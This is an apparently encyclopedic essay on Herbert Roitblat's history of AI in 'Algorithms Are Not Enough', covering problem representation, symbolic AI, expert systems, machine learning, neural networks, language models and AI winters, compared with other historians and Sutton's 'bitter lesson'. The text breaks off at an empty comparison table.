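# Herbert Roitblat's history of artificial intelligence in "Algorithms Are Not Enough"

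## The book and the distinctions its history rests on

*Algorithms Are Not Enough: Creating General Artificial Intelligence* is a book by the psychologist and data scientist Herbert L. Roitblat about what artificial intelligence (AI) has achieved and what it still lacks. MIT Press published it on 13 October 2020. Its subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could handle the full range of problems people handle, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads mammograms. Roitblat thinks such a machine may be possible, but that AI research so far has not been moving toward it. Much of his case rests on his reading of AI's history, in which people simplified problems until a computer could solve them.

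Roitblat took a BA at Reed College and a doctorate in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a professor of psychology at the University of Hawaii, according to *Lecturer Bios*, a page from the legal education provider NACLE. His early research was on animals. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists his 1982 article on the meaning of representation in animal memory, and Xitco and Roitblat (1996), in *Object recognition through eavesdropping*, reported that a dolphin could pick out a matching object after only listening to another dolphin inspect the sample by echolocation. He then went into data science and co-founded two companies, DolphinSearch and OrcaTec, which searched the large document collections that lawyers must go through in litigation. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document categorization in legal electronic discovery*, tested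 two automated systems on documents that 225 attorneys had sorted for a Department of Justice request, and found the systems no less accurate than a team of reviewers. So Roitblat criticizes AI while accepting that it can do narrow jobs well.

The history takes up chapters 3 to 6 of the book's twelve. Chapter 3 covers symbol systems, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people have written. Chapter 4 covers machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model's numbers from examples or rewards. Chapter 5 covers neural networks, which are models that stack layers of simple computing units, and chapter 6 covers recent advances. A chapter on human intelligence precedes the history. Later chapters cover the building blocks of intelligence, expertise and algorithms, followed by "The coming robopocalypse?" and a final chapter on general intelligence. The history's placement matters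 because Roitblat uses it as evidence about what kind of thing AI has been, with a view to what would have to change.

### Problems and their representations

Roitblat's history depends on a few terms, and the central one is *representation*, the form in which a problem is presented to a solver. It defines what counts as a state, a move, an input or an output. In chess, the states are positions of the pieces and the moves are the legal moves. The representation omits the weight of the pieces and the material of the board, which aren't needed, since two people can play a whole game by calling out moves. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article he adapted from the book, Roitblat lists the parts of a representation as a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators for getting from one to the other.

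*Problem formulation* includes noticing that there is a problem, deciding what it consists of, choosing a representation, and choosing a test of success. In a passage from the book that appears in TechTalks' review *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* (2021), Roitblat credits intelligent people with doing all of this, and with recognizing what they don't know and seeking it out. In a later paper, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he illustrates the gap between formulating and solving a problem with Einstein's equation for mass and energy. Anyone who passed high-school algebra can put numbers into the equation and solve it, but formulating it took a new way of thinking about mass that conflicted with the physics of the time.

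The 2025 paper also gives the fullest version of the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, which Roitblat takes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. A *well-structured problem*, such as chess or go, has a definite test for a proposed solution, a space of states that includes the start, the goal and everything in between, and a set of permitted moves. An *ill-structured problem* lacks a defined set of states, moves or success test. Roitblat's example is climate change, where the problem could be how to take carbon out of the air, how to stop putting it in, or how to live with the results. If Venice is flooding, engineers could try to raise the city or put barriers at the mouth of the lagoon. Much of the work is deciding which problem to solve, and even afterwards nobody can say definitively whether the answer was a success. Roitblat observes that when AI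 is applied to an ill-structured problem, a person has usually first defined a well-structured problem within it, and solving that smaller problem may not solve the original.

Roitblat calls a problem a *path problem* if a solver can solve it by finding a route through a space of choices that somebody has already laid out. The solver can usually measure how far it is from the goal, and most machine learning relies on that measurement. The term covers training a neural network as well as mazes and board games. In training, the states are settings of the model's parameters, and each small adjustment is a move. Roitblat told TechTalks that learning is finding a path through a space of parameter values.

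An *insight problem* becomes solvable once the solver finds a different representation of it. In one of Roitblat's examples, a drawer holds loose socks, five black for every four brown, and you must work out how many to take out to be certain of a matching pair. The answer is three, because with only two colours, any three socks must include two of the same colour. Many educated people treat this as a sampling question and try to reason from the ratio, which is irrelevant. Working harder on the probabilities doesn't bring them closer to the answer. Roitblat stresses that with insight problems there is often no way to measure progress until the solver has the right representation, and that the rest may then take seconds. He adds that psychologists know relatively little about how people switch representations, partly because people find it hard to describe the steps they went through.

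### The mutilated checkerboard

The sock problem is solved too quickly to show much of the process. In the 2025 paper, Roitblat works through a better example, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946. A checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover it. Removing the red squares at the upper left and lower right corners leaves 62 squares. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover them.

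Thirty-one dominoes cover 62 squares, so the total doesn't rule out a covering, and the natural approach is to start laying dominoes. This already involves a representation, though it hardly feels like one. A state is a board with some dominoes on it, a move places one more domino on two empty neighbouring squares, and the goal is a board with no empty squares. A computer can search this space systematically. It takes the first empty square, tries a domino lying across, and goes on to the next empty square. Whenever it has stranded a square with no empty neighbour, it backs up and tries a domino pointing down. For a sense of scale, Roitblat mentions that the intact checkerboard has over 12 million complete coverings, though this figure doesn't include the failed attempts that the program has to work through on the cut board. No person would do this by hand, but a fast enough machine will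 exhaust the alternatives and so prove that no covering exists.

The other way is to look at the colours. If we number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and add the two numbers for each square, all the squares with even sums share a colour, in this case red. The upper left corner (1 + 1 = 2) and the lower right corner (8 + 8 = 16) both have even sums, so both are red, and removing them leaves 30 red squares and 32 black. A domino always covers two squares whose sums differ by one, so it covers one red square and one black. Any arrangement of 31 dominoes therefore covers 31 red squares and 31 black, which means dominoes cannot cover the cut board.

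The representation changes when the solver stops describing the board by where the dominoes lie and starts describing it by how many black squares and how many red squares are still empty. The puzzle then starts at (32, 30), the goal is (0, 0), and every move subtracts one from each number. The difference between them is always 2, so the goal can't be reached. Millions of arrangements that are distinct in the first method become the same state. The arithmetic is trivial, and anyone who thinks to ask can see that a domino covers one square of each colour. But the rules for placing dominoes don't mention colour, so the solver has to notice for themselves that the colours are worth counting.

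The colour count also applies to other boards, whereas the search settles only one. A ten-by-ten board with opposite corners missing would need a new and much longer search, but the colour count immediately shows that it cannot be covered. The same holds for every larger board with opposite corners missing and an even number of squares to a side. Mathematicians use the same "colouring argument" on many other tiling problems. Roitblat slightly overstates its power when he says that it would determine at once whether a larger board could be covered, because an unequal count proves that a covering is impossible, but an equal count does not by itself prove that one exists. For an ordinary board with any two squares missing, the rest can be covered exactly when the missing squares differ in colour, but proving that a covering exists in that case takes a separate argument.

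The checkerboard puzzle does not fit Roitblat's own description of an insight problem. In the article from the time of the book, he says that the solver of an insight problem receives no starting state, goal or operators, but the checkerboard solver receives all three. The puzzle is as well-structured as chess, yet insight still helps to solve it. The publisher's description of the book also blurs the categories, by presenting ill-structured situations as insight problems. Simon doubted that there was a sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems. I think it is clearer to read "path" and "insight" as describing a way of solving at least as much as a kind of problem. Roitblat partly concedes this when he says that a step-by-step procedure may solve some insight problems, though with extreme tedium. If this reading is right, we learn little from a program's success on a hard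 problem until we know who found the form in which it was solved.

Roitblat illustrates the difference with an image from Simon and the psychologist Craig Kaplan, in which someone groping for a diamond on the floor of a huge dark room eventually gives up and looks for the light switch instead. Roitblat claimed that an AI model in 2025 could search for the diamond or for the light switch, but could not change from one search to the other unless its designers had built in both. He accepted that a language model could recite the colouring argument, since people have explained it all over the web, but he doubted that it could solve insight problems nobody had yet solved.

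### What Roitblat uses the history for

Roitblat's historical thesis extends the point of the checkerboard example to AI as a whole. He argues that each major method solved a new class of problems after people had found a way to represent those problems that the method could work with. The machine then searched or made adjustments within that representation, and people got too little credit for finding it. In a passage from the book quoted by TechTalks, he writes that current approaches work because their designers "have figured out how to structure and simplify problems". By 2025 he was calling a model's dependence on structure, data and choices that people supply "anthropogenic debt". As a comparison, he said that nobody gives a runner credit for a marathon if the runner drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across.

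Stated loosely, the thesis risks being empty. Every program works in some representation, and until recently a person wrote every program, so people were always involved. The thesis becomes substantive when it claims that people did the conceptually difficult part and the machine did the rest. That claim can be checked against particular systems, and it could be true of some and false of others.

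Roitblat concludes from the history of AI that general intelligence would need the ability to create new representations for new problems, which he believes existing methods lack. A publisher's summary in a library record for the book uses Archilochus's contrast between the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. It says that researchers have been building hedgehogs, and that even a stack of hedgehogs does not make a fox. Roitblat expects no machine takeover for the same reason. The publisher's description calls a "robopocalypse" neither imminent nor likely, while the library summary calls fears of an imminent, uncontrollable explosion of machine intelligence completely unfounded. Roitblat's own article says there will be no such explosion. He made the connection explicit in 2025, arguing that a model that depends on people to set up its problems cannot be autonomous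 or escape control. He thinks the foreseeable danger is the stupidity of the machines combined with the credulity of the people who rely on them.

I think the history only partly supports this conclusion. The argument also needs the premise that a system must formulate its own problems before it can do large-scale damage, and a record of who designed which representation is not evidence for or against that premise. Timing is a separate problem. According to the same 2025 paper, general intelligence awaits discoveries whose dates are very hard to predict, progress may come in jumps, and the remaining step may be small once the right insights arrive. Someone who believes this can say that existing methods fall short, but has little basis for saying that their replacements are far off.

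## What each era solved and what people supplied, in Roitblat's account

### Symbolic AI and the chess tree

Roitblat titles his chapter on symbolic AI "Physical symbol systems", after a hypothesis that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in 1976. A physical symbol system is a machine or living thing that stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and has procedures for turning some expressions into others. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" implies that a computer with the right program could be intelligent, and "necessary" implies that anything generally intelligent, including a person, is a physical symbol system. TechTalks overstates the idea when it describes symbolic AI as assuming that any system that can compute symbols is intelligent, since that would include a payroll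 program. Newell and Simon claimed only that symbols are the right material for intelligence, and left open how to organize them.

Newell and Simon had already built two programs along these lines, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. One of their techniques was means-ends analysis, which the AI historian Pamela McCorduck describes in *This Could Be Important*. The program compares the current state with the goal and looks for an operator that would reduce the difference. If it can't apply that operator yet, it sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can. The procedure was general, but a person still had to write out the states and operators for each new problem.

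Roitblat's main example from this era is chess. Winning at chess turned out not to require general intelligence, although the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that it would. Roitblat credits this to whoever first thought of a game as a tree, perhaps the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in 1946 or the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1950. The current position is the root of the tree, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again, so choosing a move means choosing a branch.

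Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's replies leave White either a pawn up or a pawn down. After the second, they leave White either level or a knight up. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the moves are worth −1 and 0, and the program plays the second. A real program does the same with more moves per position and looks further ahead. At 30 legal moves per position, looking two moves ahead for each side means scoring 810,000 positions.

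The computer does the counting, but people supplied the tree, the values of the pieces, and the rules for skipping unpromising branches. Roitblat says that chess programs also needed better search algorithms and sufficient computing power to succeed. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. That long gap casts some doubt on the idea that the hard part was over by 1950, although much of the progress in between also came from people working on the search.

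Roitblat uses Moravec's paradox to explain why early AI did so well at things people find difficult. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, observed that it is easier to get a computer to do high-level reasoning than to give it a small child's ordinary skills. In passages of the book quoted by TechTalks, Roitblat lists chess, chemical structure analysis and calculus as relatively easy for computers, and the things a one-year-old or a rat can do as much harder. The abilities to catch balls and recognize faces evolved over millions of years, whereas intellectual work is recent and takes us effort and training. Roitblat concludes that we should doubt that intelligence consists of abilities like chess and calculus. He thinks it more likely that intelligence makes them possible.

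The paradox fits his thesis well. People had written down the rules of chess and calculus long before anyone tried to program them, so much of the formulation already existed, but nobody had written down rules for recognizing a face.

### Expert systems

Medicine has no rulebook like that of chess, so the builders of expert systems had to get the rules from specialists. Lachman's *Expert systems* traces these programs from the General Problem Solver to two Stanford projects, DENDRAL and MYCIN. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, a task Roitblat lists as "chemical structure analysis". MYCIN, which recommended drugs for bacterial infections, is not part of Roitblat's account, but it is included here because its builders measured its performance carefully.

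DENDRAL had to search through isomers, which are different arrangements of the same atoms. In a foreword to a book on the MYCIN experiments, Newell pointed out that the chemists' model of valence, the number of bonds an atom can form, gave the program a clean space to search. A carbon atom normally forms four bonds, for example, which rules out most of the arrangements one could draw. Chemists had therefore defined the space before the programmers started.

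MYCIN consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backward from possible conclusions. To test whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion, checked their conditions, and prompted the doctor for anything it could not work out from other rules. The doctor's answers were its only information about the patient. People had chosen stain, shape and oxygen as the relevant features and decided how much weight to give each combination.

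Engineers could reuse MYCIN's method in other fields, but they needed new knowledge for each one. To build PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, they took a version of MYCIN, removed the rules about infections, and worked with a specialist to write new ones. One new rule inferred emphysema from obstructed airways, poor gas exchange and enlarged lung volumes. At first the program reasoned validly from its rules but reached wrong diagnoses because people had left some rules out. The specialist and the engineers kept adding rules until most of the errors were gone.

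In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with clinicians at choosing drugs for meningitis before anyone had identified the cause. Eight judges assessed the recommendations for ten cases. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study* gives the scores as percentages of the available points: 65 for MYCIN, roughly 40 to 60 for five members of the Stanford medical faculty, 60 for a research fellow, 45 for a resident and 30 for a student. MYCIN did at least as well as the specialists, though ten cases is a small test. The modest top score suggests that the judges often disagreed about good treatment.

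Roitblat could reasonably credit this score largely to the doctors who supplied the rules. The builders of DENDRAL drew a similar lesson in their case study, *DENDRAL*, which defends a "knowledge principle" that intelligence comes mainly from specific knowledge and a simple method of inference is enough. But they meant this to apply to people as well as machines. Medical students also get most of their knowledge from others, so relying on supplied knowledge doesn't by itself distinguish MYCIN from a doctor. Roitblat answers that intelligent people also seek out what they don't know, whereas MYCIN could ask only the questions already in its rules.

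### Machine learning

Machine learning made it possible to solve many tasks for which no specialist can state the rules but examples are plentiful. In the book, as quoted by TechTalks, Roitblat says that learning systems could go beyond what people had specifically programmed and deal with new cases, at least "within a certain range". He describes such a system as three sets of numbers, which represent the inputs, the outputs and the model.

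TechTalks illustrates this with forecasting rain from humidity and temperature, and a few invented numbers show how it works. Let *h* and *t* be a day's humidity and temperature, measured as distances above or below average. The model computes

z = w₁h + w₂t + b

and turns the result into a probability of rain, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model consists of the three numbers w₁, w₂ and b. If all three start at zero, p is 50 percent whatever the weather.

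We now train the model on a humid, cool day (h = 1, t = −1) when it rained. The right answer was 1 and the forecast was 0.5, so the error is 0.5. A standard learning rule changes each weight by the error times its input, and b by the error itself. This gives w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.5 and b = 0.5. The forecast for another humid, cool day rises to 82 percent. For a dry, warm day (h = −1, t = 1), which wasn't in the training data, it falls to 38 percent. If we then train on a dry, warm day without rain, the two forecasts become 87 and 16 percent. After training on thousands of days, the model may forecast quite well.

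Learning changed three numbers. People chose everything else, including what counts as rain, how far ahead to forecast, which days to include, which measurements to use, and the weighted sum that combines them. Training can't undo the limits these choices impose. The model can't use the fact that falling air pressure often precedes rain, because it has no input for pressure. It also can't learn that rain is most likely at moderate temperatures, because a weighted sum can only push the forecast steadily up or down as the temperature rises.

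In his 2025 paper, Roitblat makes the same point with a formula from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos:

learning = representation + evaluation + optimization

In the rain example, the representation includes the two measurements and the weighted sum, the evaluation compares forecasts with what happened, and the optimization is the repeated adjustment. Roitblat attributes representation and evaluation to people. The machine carries out the optimization, but it follows a learning rule that people also invented.

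Reinforcement learning needs no labeled examples. A program takes actions in an environment, such as a game, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. It can therefore learn a task even when nobody can say what the right move is at each step. But someone still has to define the actions and the rewards. Roitblat adds that checking every combination of actions is impossible in all but trivial systems, so designers need heuristics that make the problem manageable.

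TechTalks gives the example of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. Its designers simplified the rules, for example by reducing the number of characters players could choose from. This goes further than choosing a representation, because it changes the game itself. The system learned to play the reduced game extremely well, but that is a different achievement from mastering the game people normally play.

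### Neural networks and deep learning

The earliest neural networks had a single layer of adjustable connections. Each unit, called a perceptron, adds up its weighted inputs and turns on if the total passes a threshold. A perceptron can't learn to detect that exactly one of two switches is on. The threshold can't be negative, because the unit must stay off when both switches are off. Each switch alone must push the total past the threshold, so the two together also push it past.

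Adding a layer of units between the input and output solves the problem. Roitblat notes that researchers knew this but had no algorithm for training such a network, because the examples show what the final output should be but give no target for the middle units. Backpropagation removes the need for those targets by calculating how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. It works layer by layer, starting from the output, and then adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error.

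Roitblat classes this as an insight that several people had over time. It is one of the best cases for his thesis, because the obstacle was how researchers had posed the problem, and the arithmetic was straightforward once they posed it differently.

A dispute about English verbs shows how much can depend on the way people encode the data. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland presented a network that learned to turn verb stems into past tenses. It contained no rule for adding *-ed*, and they took its success as evidence that people don't need such rules either. The network received each word as a set of overlapping triples, each made of a sound and its neighbours, so *beg* became start-b-e, b-e-g and e-g-end. This encoding is very convenient for English, where the regular past-tense ending depends on the stem's last sound. The ending is a *t*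 sound in *walked*, a *d* sound in *begged*, and an extra syllable in *wanted*.

Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, objected that models of this kind had built-in representations based on linguistic rules. They called these representations TRICS, which Ling's *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* spells out as "The Representations It Crucially Supposes". Chapter 9 of Roitblat's book is titled "Intelligent hacks and TRICS", and the capitals make it very likely that he took the word from Lachter and Bever. He also cites their paper in 2025, but on a different point, how to tell learned associations from concepts.

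Even with this help, the network did poorly on verbs outside its training set. Ling reports errors on 13 of 14 irregular verbs and 24 of 72 regular ones. The network did reproduce a well-known pattern in children, who often say *went*, then *goed*, then *went* again. But critics traced this to the training schedule, in which the number of regular verbs suddenly increased.

Later researchers fixed some of these problems and introduced new TRICS. One network had special connections that copied the stem straight to the output, which is most of what a regular past tense requires. Hoeffner (1992), in *Are Rules a Thing of the Past?*, reproduced the childhood pattern without a sudden jump in regular verbs, and his network reached 98 percent accuracy on 800 verb forms from an artificial language. However, he included three units specifically to represent suffixes, so the network didn't have to learn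 that words have them. Symbolic learning programs also relied on human adjustments. Ling got better results with decision trees, but had to change how they handled unfamiliar letters, because the standard method could have given *create* a past tense beginning with *l*.

Neural networks have since needed less of this kind of help. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) found that most of the early criticisms no longer applied to a newer type of network. The verb dispute is therefore good evidence about the networks of the 1980s but weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

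Deep learning uses networks with many layers, which people often describe as learning their own representations. For example, nobody tells an image classifier to look for edges, yet units that respond to edges appear in its early layers. In a passage from the book published in TechTalks, Roitblat calls this description incorrect because the structure of the network "determines what representations it can derive from its inputs".

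This argument is weaker than it looks. A network's structure limits which internal features it can develop, but training determines which of them it does develop, and with millions of weights the designers can't predict the result. Roitblat can fairly say that the designer chose the representation in the sense of choosing the network's inputs, outputs and test of success. But the people he disagrees with usually mean the internal features, and they are right about those.

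Roitblat's 2025 paper gives a better example of a designer doing the hard part. A Bongard problem shows six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what all the drawings on one side share that those on the other side lack. The answer could be almost any visual idea. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev applied deep learning to these puzzles. He first trained a network on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. He then showed the system five drawings from each side and had it choose which of two further drawings belonged on the left. Roitblat points out that this turned an open-ended search for a concept into a choice between two pictures. Kharagorgiev himself said that the method worked on a simplified form of the problem.

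### Language models and anthropogenic debt

Roitblat extended his account to large language models after the book came out. These models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represent each token as a list of numbers, and learn to predict the next token. A single model can then translate, summarize and answer medical questions. Roitblat attributes this range to people, who worked out how to turn all these tasks into continuing a text. He argues that the model can solve a problem only if its training data contain a suitable pattern to paraphrase.

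As part of his evidence, Roitblat (2024) reports in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* that he asked ChatGPT which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead. The model answered that they weigh the same, although a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. A web search gave him 4,750 results for a version of the familiar riddle with a pound of each, and only one for his version. He concluded that the common wording had determined the answer.

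That is a plausible explanation of one error by one version of ChatGPT, but it is harder to see what would count against the general claim. Roitblat argues that a correct answer doesn't reveal how a model reached it, so he treats only its mistakes as informative. He is right that a test score alone can't settle the matter, but by this standard a model could improve indefinitely without giving him a reason to change his mind.

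The 2025 paper makes the case for "anthropogenic debt" with two lists. The human list has 17 entries:

- Several concern the network's design, such as the number and types of layers, the connections between them, and how much text the model can take in at once.
- Others concern training: the data, the training task, the method of adjusting parameters, the measures of progress, and the feedback people give on the model's answers.
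- The rest include the choice of problems, the prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The machine list has one entry, the adjustment of parameters through gradient descent, which means changing them in small steps that reduce the error.

The lists show how much people do, but we can't judge from their lengths who did the difficult part. Engineers can find the number of layers by trial and error, while the single entry for the machine covers everything the model extracts from its training text. The training data also differ from the other human contributions because people wrote most of that text for their own purposes, not to structure a problem for a machine. A model that depends on this text has learned from people, as students do, but those people hadn't necessarily solved its problems already.

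Roitblat's example of the importance of prompts has a similar weakness. In a 2024 trial, researchers compared a language model working alone with doctors who could consult one. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model that worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference between the groups to the quality of the prompts. The prompts may explain part of it, but the doctors also made the final diagnosis themselves and could have ignored good advice from the model. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to give the doctors the refined prompt as well.

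## How standard histories explain the same decades

Roitblat's history explains why particular methods worked on particular problems. Historians of AI have more often asked why governments and companies invested heavily in the field and then withdrew their money, or why researchers nearly abandoned neural networks around 1970 and later returned to them. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, also asks why the successful methods succeeded, but in places gives the opposite answer to Roitblat's.

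### Ideas, institutions and money

Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) begins long before the computer, with real and fictional attempts to create artificial minds, and presents modern AI as the latest and most successful of them. She treats the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College as the turning point. It brought together researchers whose separate projects shared some basic assumptions, and she calls it "a rite of tribal identification" that shaped later research and personal relations. She credits Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw with setting the tone of the next decade.

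Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, writes as an insider with fifty years in the field and devotes a chapter to programming languages, laboratories and research funding. Faggella (2015), who interviews Nilsson in *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The 'AI Winter'*, dates the first boom to the mid to late 1960s, when MIT, Stanford and the research institute SRI set up AI laboratories. The boom of the 1980s grew out of commercial expert systems and the political support of Japan's government, which backed a "Fifth Generation" project to build computers for AI. Nilsson counts Britain's Alvey programme, Europe's ESPRIT and an American research consortium among the effects of the Japanese project.

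The first *AI winter*, a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply, came between these booms. In Britain it followed a report by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for the Science Research Council, which funded university research and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He saw some value in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but was scathing about the work in between, such as building general-purpose robots. He concluded that no part of the field had made the major impact that researchers had promised.

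Lighthill blamed much of this on the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A chess program must score 810,000 positions to look two moves ahead for each side, and more than 650 billion to look four moves ahead for each. Lighthill thought programs had escaped the explosion only in narrow fields where their designers had built in a lot of detailed knowledge. This is close to the thesis Roitblat put forward almost fifty years later, although Lighthill was advising a funding body and Roitblat is asking what general intelligence would take.

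Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* opens with a history of the field, call the years from 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality". They say Lighthill's report led the British government to stop supporting AI research in most universities. British confidence in the field took almost a decade to recover. DARPA, the American defence research agency, also cut its funding for academic AI in 1973 and 1974, but for its own reasons, including a disappointing programme on speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon University.

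The second AI winter began in 1987, when sales collapsed for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language that most American AI researchers used. The next year the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large Pentagon programme, cancelled new spending on AI. American Heritage reports that a few of the decade's industrial applications succeeded but most did not. Russell and Norvig attribute the failures both to extravagant promises and to expert systems themselves, which were hard to build and maintain, handled uncertainty badly and could not learn from experience. Roitblat's thesis helps explain the failures, because writing new rules for every field is expensive, but their timing depended on hardware prices and military budgets.

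Even the dates of the winters are uncertain. Faggella puts "the AI Winter" in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but Nilsson's book covers the early 1980s in a chapter called "Boomtimes" and places the winter after it. According to the chronology *AI winter*, the name dates from a public debate at a 1984 conference, when expert systems were still booming. "Winter" is a loose label for several cuts that affected different countries and branches of AI at different times.

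### Symbols against neurons

Historians who see AI as two rival fields give another account of the winters. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), trace both fields to the 1950s. Symbolic researchers took problem solving as their model of intelligence, while neural network researchers took learning. Both groups had early successes and made exaggerated claims, but by 1970 the symbolic researchers controlled nearly all the money, journals and graduate programmes.

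The usual explanation is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a symbolic AI laboratory at MIT and competed with neural researchers for support. They proved that a single-layer perceptron needs an impractically large number of units to tell whether an odd or even number of points in an image are on, or whether those points form one connected figure. These proofs don't apply to networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers was sterile. They called testing this judgment an important research problem, but most of the field treated the question as settled.

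An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) repeats a common view that *Perceptrons* led to an AI winter, 15 years without AI research. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's history contradicts this, since the worst years for neural networks included some of the best for symbolic AI. They think the book persuaded people so easily because Western philosophers since Plato had assumed that understanding a subject means having a theory of its basic elements and rules. A more practical reason, they say, is that symbolic programs were proving theorems with little effort, while perceptron researchers needed an immense amount of calculation to distinguish horizontal lines from vertical ones.

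*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains the decline of neural networks in terms of money and alliances. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran starts from the principle that scientists can always read the same evidence in more than one way, so a controversy ends only when one side gathers enough support for its reading to prevail. DARPA backed symbolic AI, whose laboratories also monopolized access to computers. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, lost most of his funding when Congress restricted Pentagon research money to work of direct military relevance. He kept building a perceptron called Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak. His colleague David Block protested in 1970 that Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, had analysed a machine no enthusiast would consider typical. Two other important groups had given up on neural networks before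 the book came out.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the story of a decisive refutation became official because symbolic AI had won, and that people rewrote it when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Minsky and Papert's own comments on their book *Perceptrons* illustrate this. In 1981 Minsky said that the book had put a stop to the thousands of papers on perceptrons. In 1988 Papert stressed that more than half of the book reported things perceptrons could do.

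Olazaran goes too far when he treats technical superiority only as a result of winning a scientific dispute, never as a cause. He accepts that researchers did not know how to train multilayer perceptrons properly, and more grants alone would not have solved that. But funding affects how many people work on a problem, so Olazaran complements Roitblat's history by explaining why so few people were looking for backpropagation, which Roitblat identifies as the missing insight.

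Dreyfus and Dreyfus also divide symbolic AI into ten-year stages. From 1955 to 1965 researchers concentrated on representation and search. From 1965 to 1975 they built "microworlds", small artificial domains such as the toy blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss and move. They hoped to enlarge and combine these domains until they approached the real world. From about 1975 they faced the problem of common sense, the background understanding that people bring to ordinary situations and that nobody had managed to write down as facts and rules.

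The brothers also had doubts about neural networks, and raised one of them three decades before Roitblat did. A network has to generalize from examples, but examples never fully determine the right generalization. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps are 2, 4 and 6. Designers get around this by choosing a network structure that allows only the generalizations they consider reasonable. The network then shows "the intelligence built into it by the designer", but lacks the common sense to adapt to other contexts.

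Dreyfus and Dreyfus differ from Roitblat on what general intelligence requires. Roitblat wrote in 2025 that it needs internal structures between input and behaviour, including some way to represent truth. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that everyday skill involves no theory of the world, and that a network might require a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalize as people do.

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) follows the rivalry into the era of deep learning. It charts the influence of the two sides using 106,278 publications with neural-network terms and 65,522 with symbolic ones, and finds that the hundred authors most cited in papers on AI fall into two distinct clusters. The chart depends partly on the choice of search terms, but the clusters support the idea that AI is two fields sharing a name. The paper attributes the neural revival to researchers who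 used large amounts of data and greater computing power to bring back the learning machines of cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) gives computing power even more weight in *The Bitter Lesson*. His main conclusion from seventy years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation, by which he means search and learning, are the most effective in the end by a large margin. He argues that researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical project takes, a simpler program can do enough extra searching or learning to overtake one with built-in knowledge.

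Suppose built-in human knowledge makes a program perform as well as a plain program with ten times its computing power. If the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, the plain program reaches that level in under seven years. However, the program with built-in knowledge can run on the new machines too, so falling prices alone would never close the gap. Sutton's argument also requires built-in knowledge to hinder progress. He argues this partly on the grounds that the world is endlessly complex, so designers will never finish describing it, and that putting people's discoveries into a program makes it harder to see how discovery works.

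Sutton's main cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue won at chess by deep search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed the many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on recordings displaced programs built around knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks the field has been slow to accept the lesson because researchers enjoy putting their own understanding into a program.

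The four cases in Sutton's short essay show a striking pattern, but they are not a survey of the field. The phrase "in the end" also makes his claim hard to refute with counterexamples, because he can say of any successful knowledge-based method that computation hasn't caught up with it yet.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The table compares the four ways of telling the history, with Roitblat's in the top row.

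| What drives the history | How the periods divide | What ends a period | What counts as progress | Who or what gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
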